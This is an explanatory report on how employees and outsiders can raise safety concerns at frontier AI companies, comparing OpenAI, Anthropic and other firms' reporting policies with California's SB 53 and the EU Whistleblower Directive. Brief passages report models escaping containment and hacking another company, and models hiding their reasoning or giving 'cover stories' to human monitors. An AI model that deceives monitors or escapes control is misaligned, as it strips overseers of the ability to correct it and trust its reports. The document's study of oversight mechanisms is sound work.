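# Channels for employees and outsiders to raise safety concerns inside AI companies

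## What the channels are and who uses them

Channels for raising safety concerns at AI companies let people who know of a danger in an AI system, or in how a company builds and tests it, tell someone who can act. The company provides internal channels, such as a manager, a hotline or a board committee. External channels lead to bodies outside the company, such as regulators. Companies set up internal channels largely through their own policies, but legislators in California, the European Union and elsewhere have added duties for some companies and forbidden retaliation against some of the people who speak up. Retaliation is any harm an employer inflicts because someone raised a concern, including dismissal, demotion and loss of equity.

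Staff have been asking for better ways to raise concerns for some time. In 2024 several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, joined outside researchers in an open letter that argued for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned publicly and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A New York Times article that The Irish Times also carried described the burst of messages among staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google that followed. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had only said publicly what colleagues had all been saying.

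An invented case makes the distinctions easier to see. An engineer works for a company that has published a safety framework, a document promising to run certain tests before anyone inside or outside the company uses a new model. For nine days, her colleagues have used a new model to write code and run experiments. The public cannot use it yet. While looking for something else in the test records, she notices that one of the promised tests, a check on whether the model tries to evade monitoring, has no result. The company did not run it, and she does not know whether anyone decided to skip it, or who. Nothing has gone wrong so far.

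### What counts as a safety concern

The engineer has a safety concern, meaning a belief, held in good faith and on reasonable grounds, that a company's AI systems or its handling of them could cause harm. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) contains a similar definition, which covers risks to customers, third parties or society and gives inadequate mitigations as an example. The policy uses "good faith" to mean a reasonable belief. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that somebody should look further, not proof that the model is dangerous.

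The missing test the engineer found may or may not be a breach of law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, uses nearly the same example. A company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol may create a clear risk without breaking any law, and many existing whistleblower protections cover only reports of legal violations. Three months after the report appeared, California enacted SB 53, under which the largest frontier AI developers face penalties for failing to follow their own published frameworks. So whether the missing test breaks the law depends on where the engineer works and how big her employer is.

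The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a set of survey questions for AI companies, lists violations of a safety framework separately from "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies". It also lists pressure to suppress concerns and misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public. If a manager told an engineer to describe incomplete testing as complete in a letter to a regulator, she could report the pressure and the false statement as well as the incomplete testing. The false statement might be a more serious legal matter than the incomplete testing.

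A workplace grievance is a complaint about how the company treats someone at work, such as a bad review or a quarrel with a colleague. OpenAI's definition of misconduct excludes "purely interpersonal issues" unless they involve a breach of policy or law. But a grievance can also be a claim of retaliation, for example if the engineer's manager takes her off the project the day after she asks about the test.

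Research disagreements are harder to separate from safety concerns. Suppose the team had run the test but the engineer thought it was far too easy. She and her colleagues would have the same facts but judge them differently. OpenAI tells staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, and asks them to consider whether colleagues decided in good faith, on sound reasoning and after real debate. But the company also lets staff raise concerns about gaps in its testing and launch processes, and an employee who thinks a test measures the wrong thing may have spotted a larger danger than a missing result. Nobody has a clear rule for such cases. A skipped test is easier to judge because people can check whether a result exists.

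OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework (its version of a safety framework) as a safety concern, and it handles the two differently. An engineer there would have to classify her report by whether someone else acted intentionally, which she doesn't know.

### Why insiders matter

AI companies use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework, acknowledges the danger in this and commits the company to publishing Risk Reports. These must cover some models that only its staff use, including any deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Unreleased models can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Customers and independent researchers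 cannot test a model before they have access to it, so until then nearly everyone who might notice a problem is employed by the company or under contract with it.

Much of the evidence is confidential too. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, gives the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, and relies partly on them to object if the public version omits something an outside safety researcher would need. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 large developers on public disclosure in 2024. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for measures against them. Those figures predate SB 53 and may well have improved. But no plausible improvement would reveal what the engineer found, an empty field in an internal database. Someone reading her company's published summary could not tell whether the company had never run the test or had run it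 without disclosing it.

Employees can also lack relevant information. An engineer may see only one set of records and not know that another team ran a test and filed the result elsewhere. OpenAI gives a similar reason for wanting staff to raise safety matters in ordinary discussion first, saying that judging them takes a lot of context.

### From employee to company

Information about a safety problem can pass from an employee to the company, from an outsider to the company, from an employee to an outsider, or from an outsider to an employee. The rules and the people who could learn of the problem differ in each case.

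Inside the company, the engineer would probably begin with her manager or whoever runs the tests. If the answer does not satisfy her, she can go to the legal staff, to the compliance staff, who make sure the company follows the law and its own rules, or to a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Senior leadership and the board sit above these. At OpenAI, compliance staff can pass a safety concern up to a Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system, a general forum for concerns and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The anonymous channel is the one that fits a missing test. Reports of noncompliance at Anthropic can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, or to an executive who does not report to that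 officer. If the problem is the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.

Contractors, people or firms that work for the company without being its employees, could find the same gap, for example while maintaining the testing software. OpenAI extends its policy to them, but Bommasani and colleagues treat legal protection for contractors as an open design question, because wider coverage improves accountability but also requires companies to build more reporting channels.

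Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect and remove directors. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the company's prospectus. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 account of the design, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that it expected trustees to stay out of day-to-day decisions. The trustees receive briefings on risk and may request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic does not name them as recipients of staff reports about noncompliance, so an engineer there would reach them through the board or by writing to them on her own initiative.

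Whether a concern leads to action also depends on who has the authority to act on it. In the commentary *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026), an adviser on AI standards, notes that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust must approve it only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. Sharma asks how these people would resolve a disagreement, and whether the safeguards would survive the cost of a delay. NPR reports that the seven co-founders, if unanimous, could dissolve the Trust with the support of a majority of voting shareholders.

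### From outsider to company

An outsider would seldom learn that the test was skipped. A university researcher might see the consequence months later, when the released model evades monitoring in an experiment, and report it to the company. An outside evaluator, an independent organisation that examines a company's models or safety practices, is better placed to discover the omission because it can ask for the test result and notice that none arrives.

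Evaluators differ a good deal in their independence and access. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish assessments by the developer itself, by contractors it hires, and by third parties with no commercial ties to it. Some companies have now agreed to embedded evaluators, who get roughly the same access to systems, documents and staff as an employee. Such access can reveal facts about the company as well as its models. For example, WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* mentions an independent evaluation by the nonprofit METR, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

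Campaign groups also use this route, usually with public material. AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes how the group assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy with a panel of experts and sent the findings to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI later expanded the policy. The timing suggests that the assessment contributed, but OpenAI may have had other reasons, including SB 53.

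### From employee to outsider

The engineer can take what she knows to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist, a union, a campaign group or a friend at another company. Her legal position would vary with the recipient, even if she reported the same facts. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making, and whether hers qualifies depends on what it contains, who she is and who receives it.

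OpenAI tells its staff that they may go to an outside authority, such as Congress or the California Attorney General's hotline, at any time without informing the company first. The same policy treats unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct. Such confidentiality rules are the background to OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. Former employees cannot be dismissed, but they may still hold equity in the company or owe it confidentiality.

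Employees may disclose information in conversation without thinking of it as disclosure. The Irish Times reported that after Coxon's resignation, AI researchers used office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss how to organise. If the engineer mentions the missing test at a dinner where one guest works for a rival, the information has left her company, regardless of her intent.

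### From outsider to employee

Outsiders contact staff to share information or to ask for it. Regulators and evaluators mostly ask. When an evaluator interviews the engineer and asks whether every promised test took place, the engineer gets a chance to speak that she might never have sought herself.

Campaign groups and unions mostly start by giving people information. AIWI wants policies published partly so that AI workers can understand their own protections. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, addresses the public and lawmakers, but AI staff read its arguments too. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it days after Coxon left and urged those who stay in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage. A union may send a nonemployee organiser, a representative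 who doesn't work for the employer whose staff it wants to reach. None of these people knows about the skipped test when they make contact. They might tell the engineer that a hotline exists or that colleagues share her worry, but she decides what to do next. Employers sometimes want to keep such visitors out, and US labour law limits when they can.

### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for human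 monitors. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training of new models to stop. Staff also said they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

One option under debate is to keep the most capable models for internal use only. That would make discoveries like the engineer's more important, since the tests before internal use would be the last ones before any use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a summary of the Axios account, mentions researchers' warnings that internal testing and use also carry risks. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson told her the company had adopted new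 safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Mills names none of the employees and publishes no internal documents or test results. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* notes that she also gives no response from executives to the charge about profits. She does not report whether any of her sources had first gone to a compliance team, a hotline or a board member. That last omission matters most for judging the channels, because people who never tried the internal routes would tell a reporter much the same thing as those who tried them and got nowhere. Six people had told The New York Times in September that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause, so at least some concerns had reached those executives by then, but nothing links those workers to Mills's sources.

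Members of Congress responded within the day. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Such testimony would take the matter from a newspaper to a legislature, one of the outside authorities OpenAI already tells its staff they are free to approach.

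## How AI companies' internal reporting policies work

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy for reporting safety concerns internally. OpenAI's covers almost anything an employee might report, while Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI keep their equivalent documents private, so outsiders know them mainly through codes of conduct and survey answers.

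A published policy is only a statement of intent. AIWI warns staff that these policies create no enforceable rights unless the company explicitly says they do. It also warns that standard American employment contracts allow dismissal at any time, which usually leaves management free to act as it likes.

### OpenAI's policy, step by step

OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy dates from 12 January 2026. It applies to employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company, including the "extended workforce" that other firms employ on its behalf. OpenAI asks these contractors to tell their own employer first if a concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. A contractor who found that OpenAI's staff hadn't run a test they were supposed to run could go straight to OpenAI. The policy mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European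 Union, which protects them, along with job applicants, suppliers and shareholders, as far as EU law requires.

OpenAI's process depends on whether it treats a report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. An employee can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal team, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline for anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews the people involved and determines whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The person who reported gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including those involving retaliation, OpenAI may also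 ask that person how they are being treated 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

OpenAI's procedure for AI safety concerns is much looser. OpenAI prefers that staff raise these concerns through ordinary discussion, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts and checks whether the right decision makers acted on sufficient information. It may decide that the concern is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people are already handling, or it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the employee when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for doing so.

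There is a reasonable case for using the lighter procedure for disputed evaluations, because researchers argue about tests all the time and formally investigating every dispute would make people more guarded about what they wrote down. But the procedure also applies to noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, which is more like breaking a promise than disagreeing about a test.

OpenAI's anonymity provisions are fairly strong. Its Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024, accepts spoken and written reports, and the company says it cannot see metadata that would identify the sender. The compliance team can send questions back through the line, and the sender chooses whether to answer. When someone reports by name, OpenAI shares the name with those who need to know it. Only the EU appendix requires the person's consent before OpenAI shares the name more widely.

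OpenAI gives staff no separate route for reporting a senior executive. The conflict check should keep an accused executive off the case, but it is part of the misconduct procedure, and the policy does not specify who "the appropriate manager" would be if the accused were the chief executive. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegation is. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about such reports in a survey for its 2025 safety index, OpenAI answered that staff could report to a board member or committee, and that its investigators could look into senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. Those would be real safeguards, but the January policy does not list the board among the places to take a report, so an employee who relied on the policy would not know that option existed.

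### What OpenAI changed from the 2024 version

In October 2024, OpenAI published a three-page policy (OpenAI, 2024) that counted an AI safety concern as misconduct only if someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI treated concerns about launches or the research roadmap as complaints about business decisions and referred them to the responsible teams. An engineer who thought a safety test was too easy could therefore have had her complaint sent to the people who designed the test. The thirteen-page 2026 version gives such concerns their own category and sends them through Compliance, which can still conclude that the matter is a business decision and take it no further.

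At OpenAI, compliance took over much of the legal team's role. The deadlines for misconduct reports are new, since the 2024 version of the policy offered feedback only "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis". OpenAI also added Congress and the California Attorney General to its examples of outside authorities.

OpenAI's 2024 policy forbade personnel to try to identify who sent an anonymous report. The 2026 version omits that ban, though it includes the assurance about metadata and a promise to respect anonymity. Colleagues who guess from the details are probably a bigger threat to anonymity than metadata is. The company also dropped its request that staff not conduct their own review or investigation. That should help someone like the engineer, who has to look through records before she can tell whether a test is missing or misfiled.

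### AIWI's assessment

AIWI judged the 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU Whistleblowing Directive, and used Future of Life Institute data to compare the policy with reported practice. Its six outside contributors included a San Francisco employment lawyer, a former Apple employee who had spoken up there, and Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who led work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. Two of the six came from Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the German organisation that hosts AIWI, so not all of them were independent of AIWI.

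AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's earlier policy listed seven priority problems. AIWI objected most to the legal team's control of the process, because company lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the person reporting. It also found no sign that the board supervised the system, and no commitment to give any information to people who report concerns. In a preliminary review of the 2026 version, AIWI concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the new version the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company.

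OpenAI's policy still offers no appeal and no way for an employee to take a concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI doesn't promise not to claim attorney-client privilege over internal discussions of a report, which could leave a dismissed employee without evidence. AIWI also noted that the policy omits some commitments required by California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to the person who reported, but acknowledged that OpenAI might do these things without writing them down.

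The count of eight probably makes OpenAI's policy look better on safety concerns than it is. AIWI treats the new deadlines as a general improvement, but OpenAI sets them only in the section on misconduct. Someone who reports a safety concern gets the new category and the new reviewers, but no deadline for an answer.

AIWI also discussed its findings with OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received the findings, so the assessment may have had less influence than the timing suggests.

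### The skipped test at OpenAI

Suppose the engineer who found the missing test result works at OpenAI. Her concern could stall at any of these points:

1. She asks her manager, who answers that somebody is looking into it. OpenAI expects managers to escalate promptly but gives no number of days. She can go to Compliance without waiting, if she knows that.
2. Compliance has to choose a procedure before anyone knows whether the omission was deliberate, and OpenAI does not explain how a case moves from one procedure to the other. If Compliance guesses wrong, the deadlines for misconduct reports may never apply.
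3. Compliance needs experts who understand the test. The people who know it best may be the ones who failed to run it, and the safety procedure contains no conflict check.
4. If she reports anonymously, she has to choose how much to include. Naming the model and the database might identify her to the few colleagues who use those records. Leaving them out might give Compliance too little to work with.
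5. A senior researcher tells Compliance that he knew about the gap and judged the risk to be low. On OpenAI's standard, the right person may then have decided on sufficient information. Compliance could close the matter with the test still not run, because it asked who made the decision and not whether the company had kept its published promise.
6. Compliance sees no need to involve the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, and she has no right to insist. Even the advisory group does not have the last word: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a recommendation that OpenAI remove the leadership's power to override it.
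7. Compliance tells her that the review has concluded. It need not tell her whether anyone ran the test, and she cannot appeal.

OpenAI's policy doesn't require it to suspend a model during a review, so when an employee reports a missing test, her colleagues may keep using the model. She can take the matter to a public authority at any stage. Asking an outside researcher whether the missing test matters would be riskier, because OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI cited mishandling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, but the three call that reason a pretext.

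### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its internal reporting policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not made public at the time.

Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and directors. AIWI thought that research partners and evaluation organisations could use it too, but wanted Anthropic to confirm this. If they can, an outside evaluator who asked for a test result and never received it would have a formal way to report the problem. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic said it protected contractors, former employees, suppliers and academic collaborators from retaliation.

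Anthropic staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, except those about the officer's own conduct. In the December version of the policy, those went to Anthropic's president, and the route must now include a director. The officer also helps decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, so an engineer who reports that a test was missing from an assessment might be reporting to the person who signed it off. Even in good faith, the officer could find reasons why the omission hadn't mattered. The option of going to an executive outside the officer's team is useful for this reason.

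The Future of Life Institute scored the 24 March 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. It gave full marks for anonymous two-way communication and for the list of prohibited retaliation, but zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, giving feedback within three months, and appeals. Anthropic employees therefore have strong written protection but no date by which to expect an answer. OpenAI employees with safety concerns have no such date either.

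The scope of Anthropic's anonymous channel may also leave a gap. The channel is for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers different risks. The framework addresses attacks on computer systems, for example, while the policy's thresholds currently concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. An employee who discovered a skipped cyberattack test may therefore have found a breach of the framework, which California can enforce, but the anonymous channel would not clearly cover it. Anthropic may well accept such a report anyway, or handle it under an unpublished policy. The employee could also use the general forum, though Anthropic does not describe it as anonymous.

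Anthropic has promised to use internal and external reviews to monitor how well it follows its policy. AIWI believed this was the first such public commitment from a frontier AI company, but had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind said in the 2025 survey that its whistleblowing policy was public, citing Google's code of conduct, and that it also had several internal policies on the subject. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy. However, the code describes channels for raising concerns, forbids retaliation, and applies to contractors as well as employees.

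The unpublished part of Google DeepMind's policy sounds better than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has released. Google DeepMind said in the survey that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and a final outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the person who reported may escalate the matter inside the company or to a regulator. The policy also covers credible safety concerns that violate no specific rule. If all this is accurate, the engineer would do better there than at OpenAI. But nobody outside the company can read the text, and the Future of Life Institute's scores are hard to reconcile with the survey answers. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for feedback within three months. *AI Companies*, AIWI's page for its publication campaign, also cites an evaluation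 of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three.

Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is available to covered staff but not to the public. In 2026, Meta told the Institute that it was developing further protocols for AI risks. These would let employees anonymously report breaches of Meta's AI safety framework, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. All reports would go to an internal governance function, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, who may have approved the launch that an employee is worried about.

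The only public statement the Institute found from xAI is that its staff have protections when they report "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. In the 2025 survey, the company said its internal policy covered violations of law, but it did not select the options for breaches of its safety framework or for safety concerns that involve no broken rule. The policy would cover the engineer's discovery only if omitting the test was illegal.

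The Institute mentions Microsoft, alongside Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of openness about internal whistleblowing systems, which includes publishing annual statistics. It does not grade Microsoft. The company's disclosures cover reports of every kind and don't show how it would handle a report about a skipped AI safety test.

In the table below, italics mark entries based on survey answers or the Institute's scores rather than on a company's published documents or AIWI's reading of them.

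| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Yes; sometimes their own employer first | *Yes* | Yes, *with fewer channels* | *Not clear* | *Not clear* |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside service | *Yes, with technical safeguards* | *Yes, in planned protocols* | *Yes, no safeguards specified* |
| Deadlines | Misconduct: 2 business days, then 30 days. Safety: none | *None credited* | *7, 30 and 90 days* | *None credited* | *None* |
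| Independent investigation | Conflict check for misconduct only | *Yes*, but the officer in charge of the policy receives reports | *Yes* | *Not clear* | *Yes* |
| Route to the board | If Compliance chooses | A director receives reports about the officer | *Separate route for reports about executives* | *None credited* | *None credited* |
| Concerns that break no law | Yes | Breaches of its scaling policy; a forum for others | *Yes* | *Planned, for framework breaches and catastrophic risks* | *No* |

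The "yes" entries for independent investigation deserve some suspicion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the most favourable answer available, which was that investigators can start work, examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Because all four gave the same answer, it is little help in comparing them.

The Institute's overall scores should also be interpreted with care. It rates each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups and averages the groups. In July 2026, Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. On the group of items about checking that the system works, Meta earned points only for staff training, and every other company scored zero.

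Two of OpenAI's ratings conflict with its policy. The Institute gave the company 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although the policy describes this and OpenAI scored 10 for it in 2025. The Institute also gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate route for reports about executives, which the policy lacks. Each item is worth a quarter of a point overall, so the two errors cancel out. But a quarter of a point is nearly the whole gap between first and third place, so the order of the top three means very little.

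Some, perhaps most, of Meta's rise from 2.2 to 4.7 came from answering the Institute's survey. Meta did not answer the 2025 survey, and the Institute gives a zero where it has no information.

### The campaign for publication

AIWI wants companies to publish enough about their reporting policies that outsiders no longer have to rely on surveys. It launched its campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. The campaign defines levels of openness. At Level 0, a company discloses only that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including its channels, deadlines and protections. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received, how many people reported anonymously and how many later complained of retaliation.

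When the campaign began, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies AIWI tracks that had published its internal reporting policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025, and AIWI praised it for acting without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That praise may be generous, since California's governor had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published theirs when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. On 23 July, Anthropic updated the public summary of its practices, which describes its staff channels.

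Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that executives may fear a generous policy would make their companies unmanageable or give staff cover to release trade secrets. Those fears are about what a policy should permit, and are a weak reason to keep outsiders from reading it. AIWI points out that the policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, which are of no use to a competitor. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

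Level 2 would reveal much more than another published policy, because a company can describe a well-designed hotline that people don't trust enough to use. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has informally released some information about the use of its channel in a review with METR, but AIWI rates no frontier AI company at Level 2.

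## Legal duties to receive a concern and act on it

A company can change its own reporting policy at any time, so employees need to know what the law would still require. A law on reporting can impose up to three duties: to provide a channel, to investigate reports, and to correct any problems the investigation finds. For example, a company may have an excellent hotline but never investigate an engineer's report of a missing test, or may investigate it carefully and still decide not to run the test.

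Five sets of rules matter most for AI companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of the most capable models. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, covers employers in nearly every industry. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Section 301 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) covers companies listed on American stock exchanges. Delaware courts hold directors of companies incorporated there, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to a duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to maintain a reporting system and respond to warnings.

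| | Provide a channel | Investigate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, for covered employees of large frontier developers | Implied | Only through a separate duty to follow the company's own framework |
| Whistleblower Directive | Yes, for workers, at 50 or more workers | Yes | "Where relevant" |
| Code of Practice | Suggested | Yearly check on whether the company followed its framework | A plan, if the company might breach its framework again |
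| Sarbanes-Oxley section 301 | Yes, for accounting and auditing | Procedures for handling complaints | No |
| Delaware duty of oversight | Some system that informs the board | Directors may not knowingly ignore warnings | The same |

None of these rules gives a company a date by which it must have fixed the problem.

### SB 53's anonymous process

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to provide an internal process for anonymous reports. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI as the only publicly known company in that group. That count now looks too low, since Anthropic has published a framework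 to comply with SB 53.

The process must be open to covered employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

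The engineer would do better to report the missing test as a breach of the company's published framework than to report a possible catastrophe, because then she wouldn't have to estimate how many people might die. But she would have to check which document promised the test. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. The group describes it as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework that largely applies to models released outside the company. If only the Preparedness Framework promised the test, skipping it before internal use might not violate SB 53. OpenAI would still have something to explain, because SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

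She might not be a covered employee either. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could include a large share of a company's staff, such as anyone who works on information security, or only the safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. It also thinks all employees can most likely use the anonymous process to report violations of law, but SB 53 requires the company to open that process only to covered employees. Older California law protects any employee who reports a violation to a colleague with authority to investigate it. Contractors have no right to use the anonymous process, and according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, legislators removed them from the bill's whistleblower protections.

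SB 53 doesn't forbid companies from trying to identify who sent a report. A report from a small group is easier to trace, so a company would be wise to open its reporting process to everyone. The law also doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so a company could put its own lawyers in charge, an arrangement AIWI objected to in OpenAI's 2024 policy.

After someone reports a concern, SB 53 requires the company to send that person a monthly update on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. Since the person may be anonymous, the company needs a system that can carry messages both ways. The law doesn't directly order an investigation, but it refers to one as though it will happen, and a court would probably expect a "reasonable" process to include at least some inquiry. Even so, a company could keep reporting each month that its work continues.

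The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a covered employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. This exception applies only to the quarterly sharing and doesn't specify who investigates. It also depends on an accusation, and the engineer doesn't know who skipped the test. If she names nobody and the head of research made the decision, he could receive her report along with the other officers. To keep it from him, she would have to accuse him without knowing whether he was responsible.

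Enforcement is weak. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report an incident. That penalty doesn't cover failing to provide the anonymous process. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's fine for breaching whistleblower protections is $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size. A covered employee could probably sue, since SB 53 lets courts award legal fees to a plaintiff who proves a violation of the section that contains the process. A company that described its hotline in its published framework would risk the penalty of up to $1 million if it stopped running the hotline, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to leave it out of the framework.

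### Articles 8 and 9 of the Whistleblower Directive

The Directive binds employers through national laws that EU member states must pass. Article 8 covers private employers with 50 or more workers, counted separately for each legal entity. For an American AI company, that entity is usually a European subsidiary. The threshold doesn't apply in some sectors, such as financial services, and member states may require channels at smaller companies whose work is risky. Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share staff for receiving and investigating reports.

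The channel must be open to the company's workers, and may also be open to self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, former workers and people who work for suppliers. A contractor who maintains the testing software would therefore have to check whether the company or national law lets her use the channel.

Article 9 requires the company to acknowledge a report within seven days and give it to an impartial person or department, who must stay in contact with whoever made it. That person or department must also follow up diligently and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If the company never acknowledged the report, the three months begin when the seven days run out. The impartiality requirement would cause trouble for a procedure like Anthropic's if the report concerned a risk assessment that the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved.

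The European Union's Directive defines follow-up as action to assess whether the allegations are accurate and, "where relevant, to address the breach reported". Elsewhere it refers to an obligation to address the breach as if that obligation were already established. The Directive's duty to correct a problem is the clearest in the five sets of rules, but its definition of follow-up also includes closing the procedure. A company that checked the engineer's report, decided the risk was low and closed the file could argue that it had done everything the Directive requires.

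The Directive offers less on anonymity than SB 53. It protects the confidentiality of people who give their names but lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

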